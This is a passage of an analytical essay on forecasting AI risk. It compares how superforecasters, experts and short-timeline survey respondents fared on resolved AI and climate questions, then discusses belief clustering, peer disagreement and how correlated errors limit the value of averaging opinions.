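The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts, and could earn money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%, respectively. The experts overlapped with the worried camp, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

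By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which such rules tend to predict well.

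AI was an exception because it changed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
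| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

An outcome is evidence for whichever group gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two groups' probabilities measures how strong that evidence is. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved rapidly. If they amount to a single result, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. The experts were less wrong than the other group, but they also gave every one of these outcomes less than a 50% chance.

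Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. A tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field would explain both results, even if the AI experts had no special insight into AI.

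The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would be hard to tell from zero. Luck also has a considerable effect on scores based on 38 questions, which would make any real link look weaker. A weak relationship may therefore exist, but for now neither camp can claim that the most accurate forecasters share its view of catastrophe.

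One reason may be that the camps made similar short-range forecasts, which would earn them similar scores even if they disagreed about 2100. A commenter on the tournament's announcement quoted its finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

Because the long-range forecasts will take so long to resolve, the organizers also had participants predict one another's forecasts. People who did this well tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts on this task gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was five people. The superforecasters' advantage on the task came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts together. Hadshar and the institute cite some evidence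 that people who predict others' forecasts well also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that extends to forecasts about 2100.

### A survey of people with short timelines

AI Digest's survey shows how well the worried camp forecasts AI progress. AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. About half of the questions were on benchmarks related to AI research, the activity that *AI 2027* predicts will set off a takeoff. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

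| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
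| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 had forecast faster gains than the others, but they were no more accurate. They scored −0.014 on average, compared with +0.059 for people with longer timelines, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily explain the gap (*p* = 0.39). The 95% interval for the longer-timelines group's advantage, calculated from that *p*-value, runs from about −0.1 to 0.24, which rules out a large difference in either direction.

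The revenue forecast was much worse. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence intervals contained the actual figure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. It's a large exception, because what customers pay is one of the better measures of usefulness.

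A few of the survey's questions were more directly about dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, and it did. Respondents also gave 60% and 65% to increases in the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, and both happened. These ratings describe what a model could do alone or help someone do, so the increases don't show that anyone built a weapon or that an AI pursued goals of its own.

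The question on public concern was the survey's closest test of beliefs about institutions, and respondents overestimated that concern. The 2025 result counts against the hope that voters would quickly force governments to act. But few people name any technology as their country's single most important problem, so the measure could easily miss a broad but milder worry.

### LEAP and the Millennium Prize Problems

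LEAP, the panel of 339 experts, forecast AI progress on seven famous mathematical problems, a harder target than any benchmark. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one, and people had solved only one in 25 years. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

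It took about a year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after running several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

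Hardly anyone expected this result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, yet he gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. LEAP's four professions gave similar forecasts, so none deserves much more credit than the others.

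Individual experts differed much more. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the result favors the first quarter by at least 5 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to identify the panelists who are most accurate on questions like these and see what they believe about other topics. That would directly test whether the people who were right about mathematics are also more worried about catastrophe.

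The question may take longer to resolve officially because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires at least two years between a solution's publication and a prize. Several panelists gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 for that reason. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. If LEAP's question depends on a prize, its 2027 version could resolve as "no" even though AI did the mathematics in 2026. Panelists who gave 2% would then score well whether they based it on the prize rules or on the mistaken belief that AI was incapable of creative mathematics.

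People could also disagree about what counts as substantial help. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes solution to mathematicians and AI models working together, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the solution follows a strategy close to one three mathematicians had suggested. Some panelists thought AI would qualify if it really sped up human work, while others wanted a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without it.

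LEAP's other early results mostly point the same way:

- **Programming.** In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five problems out of 15, and a reader noted that earlier models had already solved three between them, so AI's overall ability had improved less than the score suggests.
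- **Longer tasks.** In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.
- **Mathematics.** Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists. AI reached 94% by September.
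- **Work.** Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Todd chose which forecasts to score. Questions on which AI has beaten expectations also tend to resolve first, because AI can pass the level forecast for 2030 years early, but a shortfall can't be confirmed until 2030. The early results therefore exaggerate how much the panel underestimated AI progress on average. But these selection effects can't easily explain an error of four or five years on the programming question.

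Superforecasters have also changed their views since 2022. In spring 2026, their median date for AI that reliably does eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. A critic who cites their poor AI forecasts from 2022 is therefore criticizing views that many of them no longer hold.

### How *AI 2027* has done

The people who expected the fastest progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at roughly $20 billion against $18 billion, but scores on SWE-Bench Verified were behind.

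These grades depend on choices that the forecasters made themselves. The 65% comes from averaging by category, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress in the length of coding tasks was 1.04 times the pace of their model's central path, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. They published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can regrade them.

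How much AI speeds up AI research was one of the measures behind pace, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. This measure matters more for takeoff than any exam score, since the scenario's sudden acceleration depends on it. So far, *AI 2027*'s forecasts of ability have been too fast by a modest factor, while most experts' forecasts were too slow, sometimes by several years. Its takeoff forecast hasn't come due yet.

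### What accuracy about speed can't settle

The results on AI's abilities favor people with short timelines, a group that includes both accelerationists and much of the AI safety field. Both expected rapid progress, so these results don't favor one over the other. MIRI was fairly uncertain about dates, so nearly any result would have been consistent with its views. People in the present-harms camp who say that AI doesn't work have a harder time explaining a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although employers can still buy bad AI hiring systems.

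The normal-technology view predicts that the economy will change slowly even if AI's abilities improve quickly, so benchmarks barely test it. Revenue and use at work have grown faster than forecasters expected, which counts against it, but Todd reports no large effects on economic output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one LEAP panelist compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because capabilities grow fast but driverless cars, for example, have to get past regulators city by city. Someone who believes this can accept every benchmark result and still expect the economy to change slowly.

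None of the resolved questions tests how hard it is to align an AI far more capable than people, or whether governments would act in time. After the 2022 tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after, so agreeing on an early date would leave most of the gap. Under the same assumption, the median estimates for extinction by 2200 were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon after AGI the danger comes, which we can't learn from past forecasts.

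Ben should still change his mind somewhat. If he raises his probability of rapid progress from 10% to 30% because of the record, his estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 2.8% to 4.4%, based on the median LEAP expert's conditional forecasts. Ana can't use the same record to defend her 50% estimate, because most of it comes from her beliefs about alignment and governments.

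More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, though again mainly on the speed of AI progress, and if not, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. The experts also gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%, so if that doesn't happen, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

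## Judging what clustering implies about reliability

Where past forecasts can't settle a dispute, people sometimes judge a camp by the pattern of its beliefs. If its members' answers are all worried or all unworried, they may not be considering each question separately. Philosophers disagree about how much weight this suspicion deserves.

### Convenient agreement

The phrase "suspicious convergence" comes from arguments among effective altruists about where to give money. In the usual example, a man who loves opera concludes that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts. A friend says she cares more about human welfare, and he replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. If 100 charities' scores on the two goals are unrelated, the best one for the arts has a 1% chance of also being the best for welfare.

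A connection between two goals raises the chance that one option is best for both, but usually not by much. Fast runners tend to throw well, since both depend on fitness, yet the fastest runner is rarely the best thrower, because other abilities matter too and top athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. The claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste is similarly suspicious. It is much easier to believe that the diet is best for animals and fairly good in most other ways.

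This reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI policy. Someone who thinks a ban on advanced AI would be best for preventing extinction, protecting jobs, preserving democracy and improving schools should wonder how one policy could be best for all four. So should someone who thinks building AI as fast as possible is best for growth, safety, the poor and national security.

Judging reliability from clustering takes more care when the beliefs are about facts. It is less surprising for the worried answer to be right on two questions with only two possible answers each than for the same charity out of a hundred to come first twice. A single fact, such as AGI being easy to build, can also make several worried answers true.

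A better warning sign is how a person's beliefs respond to news. If Ana learned that AGI was forty years away, her estimate of the risk this century should fall. If it stayed at 50% and she found new reasons for it, she would probably be defending a conclusion she had already reached. It would also be odd if the news improved her opinion of how competently regulators enforce technical rules, because that hardly depends on when AGI arrives.

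### The arithmetic of a package

Heninger's nine questions have 512 possible patterns of answers, and only two are completely one-sided. If the questions were unrelated and both answers to each were equally likely to be true, the chance that the correct pattern is one-sided would be 2/512, or about 0.4%.

Even a good judge is unlikely to get everything right. Someone who is right 70% of the time on each of nine unrelated questions has about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of being right on all of them. Someone who is justifiably 90% sure of each answer has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹), so they should still expect to be wrong somewhere.

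Both figures change a great deal if the questions are linked. Suppose the nine questions fall into a smaller number of independent groups, and all the questions in a group have the same answer.

| Independent groups | Chance that the truth is one-sided | Chance of being right on everything, at 70% per group | Chance of being wrong on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4% | 4% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% | 0.2% |
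| 3 | 25% | 34% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% | 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 30% |

Real links are looser than this but can have a similar effect. If opinions follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5, 20% of people will be on the same side of the average on all nine questions. If a person's chances of being right are linked just as strongly, someone with 70% accuracy will be right on all nine about 26% of the time. These figures are close to those in the row for three groups.

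Links make it more common to be right about everything or wrong about everything, but they don't make anyone better informed. If the groups are of equal size, a person with 70% accuracy gets an average of 6.3 of the nine questions right in every row.

A one-sided set of beliefs therefore looks more suspicious the more separate questions it covers. If the questions reduce to Heninger's two categories, "AGI is simple" and "Aligning things is hard", plus a third for institutions, there is a 25% chance that the true answers all fall on the same side, which would not be unusual.

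The size of a camp is more informative. If all nine worried answers were true and the questions were unrelated, only 4% of independent thinkers with 70% accuracy would give all nine. For a fifth of them to do so, they would need to be right about 84% of the time on each question. A large camp whose members agree on all nine answers therefore suggests that the questions are linked, that the members are unusually accurate, or that they copy one another.

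### How a camp could be wrong about everything

Joshi thinks most people who hold a complete package of political views should be less confident in it. He lists nine American disputes, including abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and affirmative action, and argues that taking a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another. In the survey he uses, a single left-right scale accounted for 44% of the variation in people's answers. With nine questions, that figure would result if every pair of answers correlated at about 0.37.

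His argument depends on how badly one side must do if the other is right about nearly everything. If two camps give opposite answers to nine questions and one is right on eight, the other is right on only one, while someone flipping a coin would average 4.5. Anyone who trusts one camp's whole set of answers therefore needs to explain why so many people on the other side do worse than chance on so many unrelated subjects.

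One basic mistake can make someone wrong about many subjects if the subjects are connected. Joshi's example is an engineer planning a Moon landing who thinks lunar gravity is 2.62 m/s² when it is 1.62. All her calculations of the landing will be wrong. He therefore exempts from his argument people such as libertarians and Marxists, who may derive their politics from one principle.

Joshi looks for something else that could make one political side consistently wrong but finds no good candidate. Neither side seems to reason much better, and each distrusts some experts. Conservatives may react more strongly than liberals to threats, but that is a mistake only if the world is safer than they think. Likewise, a strong reaction to bad news is an error if AI is fairly safe and an advantage if it isn't, so a camp's gloom about AI doesn't show that it is wrong.

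The best reply for the AI camps is that each has a shared model. If MIRI is right about how training works, people who reject its account will be wrong about takeoff, how easily people can correct an AI, and the chance of extinction, much like the engineer. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society adopts technology slowly, their opponents will be wrong about several economic questions at once. But this reply covers only the beliefs that follow from the model. Joshi points out that if nine disputes rest on five principles, someone still has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five.

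Hedden argues instead that the losing side need not be bad at judging. Suppose there are 30 unrelated questions. One camp answers all of them correctly, and the other follows a leader who gets 21 right. Nobody argues about those 21, so the other nine become the famous disputes. The second camp gets all nine wrong, even though it was right 70% of the time overall. Something similar may have happened with AI, since the *AI 2027* and normal-technology writers found eleven points of agreement once they looked for them.

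This explains the losing camp, as Joshi demands, but it makes the winning camp harder to explain. An independent thinker with 70% accuracy would get all 30 questions right about twice in 100,000 attempts. Hedden accepts that the group with the right answers may be small and obscure, in which case it probably isn't one of the well-known camps.

One camp could also be right because it is more reliable in general. A commenter on *Ingroup deference* argues for deferring to effective altruists because they have long been open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and more of these possibilities have since appeared. That is a fair reason to take their views on technology seriously, but it doesn't show that they are good judges of regulators.

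Hedden's model has a surprising result for someone who has a 60% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions, and so a 0.6% chance of being right on all ten. Suppose she learns that opinions form two clusters and that she is at the center of one, but has no evidence about which cluster is correct. Her chance of being right on all ten rises to about 50%, because the correct answers probably lie at the center of one of the clusters. But her confidence in each disputed answer should fall from 60% to about 50%, and her confidence in everything the clusters agree on should rise to nearly 100%.

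The fall to 50% is what matters when deciding whether to trust Ana about governments, and it is close to what Joshi recommends. Hedden says that evidence about governments themselves could still justify more confidence.

He also suggests looking at the shape of each cluster. If 1,000 people independently answered nine unrelated questions, each with a 70% chance of being right, about 40 would get everything right and about 156 would miss exactly one. In a camp whose members copy each of a leader's answers with 95% probability, about twice as many people would match the leader exactly as would differ on one answer. A survey could count the exact matches and the single differences, although strong links between the questions would also produce many exact matches.

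The pressure on the AI camps is probably weaker than the pressure on political partisans. The correlation between the safety leaders' beliefs about timelines and risk is 0.25, lower than most of the political correlations Joshi reports, and these two beliefs have a real connection.

### Who counts as an equal

The philosopher Adam Elga, whose work Joshi discusses, offers members of a camp a way to keep their confidence. He thinks that if you disagree with someone you consider equally likely to be right, you should give both opinions equal weight. For example, if two friends with the same record in arithmetic get different answers to a long multiplication, each should think the other just as likely to be correct.

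When you judge whether someone is your equal on a disputed question, you have to leave out your own reasoning about that question. Otherwise you could dismiss anyone simply for disagreeing with you. Leaving it out is easy when the dispute is over a multiplication, but much harder when the question belongs to a set of related disputes. When Ana considers Ben's opinion on whether people will be able to correct an advanced AI, she can set aside her own reasoning about correction, but she still thinks he is wrong about how training works, how fast AI will improve and what goals it will have. She therefore has reason to expect him to be wrong about correction too, and Elga's view doesn't require her to treat him as an equal.

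She could try setting aside the whole set of questions and then asking who is more likely to be right. Elga replies that this may leave her with too little to judge by, in which case there is no definite answer about how much she should change her view.

Some numbers show how much depends on Ana's opinion of Ben. Suppose they judge a yes-or-no question independently, with *a* as her chance of being right and *b* as his. Once they disagree, her chance of being right is

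a × (1 − b) / [a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)]

If Ana and Ben are each right 70% of the time, his disagreement lowers her confidence from 70% to 50%. If he is right only 55% of the time, it falls to 66%. This fits Joshi's general point in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation* that disagreement from anyone more reliable than chance is some reason to moderate. But if Ana thinks Ben is right 30% of the time, because he has been wrong about every related question, his disagreement raises her confidence to 84%.

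But Ben can do the same calculation. He thinks Ana has been wrong about all the related questions, so he also ends up 84% confident, and they can't both have an 84% chance of being right. Each has followed Elga's advice, and their disagreement has made both of them surer. Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated factions form in much the same way.

People whose beliefs cluster may be acting in good faith. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that partisans may trust their own side because they infer that it is more likely to be right, rather than because they put loyalty ahead of accuracy. Checking one's own thinking for tribalism would therefore miss much of the problem.

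Elga's argument works better within a group of related questions than across a whole package of beliefs. If Ana thinks Ben misunderstands how AI is trained, she can reasonably trust him less about correcting AI. To trust him less about regulators for the same reason, she would have to believe that people who misunderstand AI training are also bad judges of governments. She would need evidence for that from outside the dispute, and the forecasts that have resolved don't provide it. The camps also agree on a good deal that they can use to judge each other, which makes it harder to argue that no neutral assessment is possible.

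*More hope for conciliationism* describes a largely negative reaction among philosophers to the idea that disagreement with an equally qualified person should greatly lower one's confidence. Some critics think this idea relies on false principles about knowledge, and others think it conflicts with true ones. Ana and Ben can therefore doubt that they should adopt a view midway between theirs. It is harder to justify becoming *more* confident because someone from the other camp disagrees about a subject neither of them has studied.

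### Where a belief came from

People in both camps also explain away their opponents' beliefs as merely the result of working at MIRI, or of never having met anyone who takes the risk seriously. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of his belief and a good reason for it.

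Other causes of clustering give no reason to hold the beliefs. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about language, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and was disturbed that he probably did so because he had gone to Oxford.

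White doubts that such a discovery adds anything new. According to Vavova, he thinks other facts make Cohen's worry compelling, such as the disagreement among intelligent people at Harvard. He also warns against requiring people to show that they are reliable without using any of the reasoning in question. Hardly any belief would pass that test, because a determined enough skeptic can question all our reasoning.

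Vavova replies with a thought experiment. You watch a video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that hidden messages in the video made half the participants misread the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably answer that pets clearly do help and that you therefore escaped the messages, because that answer relies on the belief in doubt.

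Vavova thinks White is wrong to treat hidden influence on a belief as a form of disagreement, because it can be a problem even when nobody disagrees with you. She proposes that people revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, which is less demanding than asking them to prove they are reliable. Under her proposal, a 50% chance of hidden influence requires some revision, but the mere possibility of it doesn't.

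Learning that Ana got her views from a safety community is therefore not enough to discredit them. Most people learned about evolution from biology teachers, and that is no reason to doubt it. It matters whether the community would have taught her those views even if they were false. Suppose Ana chose a safety fellowship over a technology-policy course because she preferred its city. If the two programs seemed equally good and their graduates reliably leave with opposite views of regulators, she would be in much the same position as Cohen.

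Vavova's principle doesn't specify how much to revise a belief, but Ana can make a rough estimate. If the fellowship left her judgment intact, she might have an 80% chance of being right about regulators. If her answer is just a product of the fellowship, she might have a 50% chance. If she thinks these possibilities are equally likely, her confidence should be 65%. Ben should do the same calculation for the places where he studied and worked.

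### A rule for discounting

The beliefs to discount are those that the camps dispute, that have little logical connection to the rest of the package, and that the person hasn't examined separately. Agreement between the camps is no reason to discount a belief. P(doom) should change when the beliefs behind it change, but reducing it separately as well would count the same problem twice.

The size of the discount depends on how well someone could guess the belief from the person's answers to unrelated questions. One way to estimate it is

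discount = c × SD × z × k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here *k* is the number of other beliefs used for the guess, which should have no logical connection to this one or to each other. The person's answers to those questions differ from the general average by an average of *z* standard deviations, and *r* is how far the correlations exceed what logic warrants. *SD* is the spread of answers to the question at issue. The chance that something other than evidence produced the excess is *c*, which people should estimate without relying on the beliefs in dispute. A half is a reasonable starting point if they have no independent reason to trust one camp's evidence more.

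The formula uses a person's other answers to estimate their general lean, then removes that lean from the answer in question. The answer should therefore move toward the average of a broad sample, which makes worried people less worried and unworried people more worried without requiring either to adopt the other camp's view.

Suppose *r* is 0.3, *z* is 1.5, *SD* is 20 percentage points, and the excess certainly came from something other than evidence. The discount is then 9 points with one unrelated belief, 14 with two and 23 with eight. This agrees with Joshi's view that the pressure to moderate grows with the number of unrelated questions. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *r* for the pair that matters most, alignment difficulty and the competence of governments.

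Ana, a hypothetical researcher, has worked on alignment for years but has read little about regulation. She puts the chance that governments will enforce AI rules badly at 90%, while the average in a broad sample is 60%. She gives a 56% chance of catastrophe if they do and ignores the risk if they don't, so her P(doom) is about 50%. She is 1.5 standard deviations more worried than average about both timelines and alignment. If *c* is one half, she should lower her 90% estimate to about 83%, which reduces her P(doom) to about 46%. If she were certain that the excess came from something other than evidence, the figures would be 76% and 43%.

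That is a small change for such a one-sided set of beliefs, because most of Ana's P(doom) comes from what she thinks would happen if enforcement failed. She has studied that question, and the rule doesn't change her answer to it. She could also replace the discount with evidence by studying how governments have handled other dangerous technologies, including the successes that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.

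**An unworried package.** Ben knows a lot about how companies adopt new technology but has never studied alignment. He gives alignment a 10% chance of proving very hard, against a broad average of 40%, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, so his P(doom) is 0.5%. He is 1.5 SDs less worried than average about both timelines and governments. The same rule raises his 10% to 17%, or to 24% if *c* is 1, which raises his P(doom) to about 0.9% or 1.2%.

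The same 7-point change lowers Ana's estimate of the risk by about 8% and raises Ben's by about 70%. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster would care about a 70% increase, though calm people may think the rule hardly affects them because their estimates remain small.

Joshi warns against switching a few beliefs at random to make a package look balanced. In his example, someone who gets mixed political opinions from reading tea leaves is no better off. He recommends looking for the evidence the other side has seen. For Ben, this means reading alignment research, including work he expects to find unconvincing.

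In his later paper, Joshi asks what to do if only one side moderates. If Ana lowers her estimate from 50% to 46% and Ben stays at 0.5%, their average falls from about 25% to 23%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Ana can avoid misleading people by publishing both her original estimate and the discounted one.

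## Combining opinions that are not independent

Averaging opinions does not remove the errors that people share. If a government asks sixty people how dangerous AI is, their average answer may therefore be only slightly more reliable than the average of six.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two people correlate at ρ. The variance of their average combines *n* individual variances with n(n − 1) shared terms of size ρσ²:

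variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of *m* people with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of opinions:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler applied this to experts and described the resulting limits as "remarkably low". Survey statisticians know the same formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work, as *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

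A person's error on P(doom) is the difference between their answer and the one they would give if they had all the available evidence and reasoned well. If the errors of the 59 safety leaders correlated at 0.3, their effective number of independent opinions would be 59/18.4, or about 3.2. Doubling the size of the group would add less than 0.1. However large the group becomes, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors. Here that limit is about 3.3.

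An ordinary margin of error leaves out any error the leaders share, because a shared error shifts every estimate by the same amount and adds nothing to the spread. Their risk estimates had an SD of 24 points, so the usual calculation gives a typical error for their average of 24/√59, or about 3 points. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, the typical error is about 16 points.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of errors has the same correlation. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* warns that Clemen and Winkler's approach gives bizarre results when some errors can almost be calculated from the others. The effective number is therefore a rough guide for a real group.

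Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled why experts' opinions correlate. Each expert in their model takes a weighted average of several cues, such as medical tests or past sales, and adds some random error. Experts agree more if they weight the cues similarly, but the correlation between the cues is especially important. Suppose one forecaster judges AI progress only by benchmark scores and another only by company revenue. If the two measures correlate at 0.8 and neither forecaster makes random errors, their forecasts will also correlate at 0.8, although they used none of the same data. Giving people different reading lists may therefore do less than hoped to make their opinions independent.

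The studies that Broomell and Budescu cite found an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff forecasting page sales at *Time* magazine, and between 0.76 and 0.97 among experts in medicine, economics and sports. If the *Time* staff's errors had correlated at 0.60, averaging their 13 forecasts would have reduced error only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones. But good judges also agree because they are right, so correlations between judgments can overstate how much error people share. However, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' judgments with the true values and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

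### Measuring dependence once the answers are known

An error is the difference between an estimate and the right answer, so nobody can yet calculate the error in a forecast of AI catastrophe. Learning whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 would give only one error per person, and measuring the correlation ρ requires errors on many questions. Researchers can measure ρ on questions that have resolved, but people who make different mistakes about benchmark scores may still share a mistake about alignment.

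AI forecasters show what such a measurement looks like. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. The effective number is then

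3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Spiro gives about 1.3, but that still means asking all three models is only slightly better than asking one. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlation.

But the figure of 0.77 exaggerates how similar the models' forecasts are, because their errors are all measured against the same outcomes. Suppose half of the events happen, and two models give unrelated random forecasts averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Both will usually be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate at about 0.86. Some of this error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict every event.

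Metaculus users' forecasts allow a rough correction. Their average squared error was 0.084, while the models' ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. If the users did as well as anyone could have, about half of the models' squared error was unavoidable. Removing that part leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5, which makes the three models worth about 1.5 independent ones. The models still share many mistakes, but fewer than the uncorrected figure suggests.

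Spiro also cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human crowds. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore plausible for the safety leaders, though it may be low for people who read the same memos.

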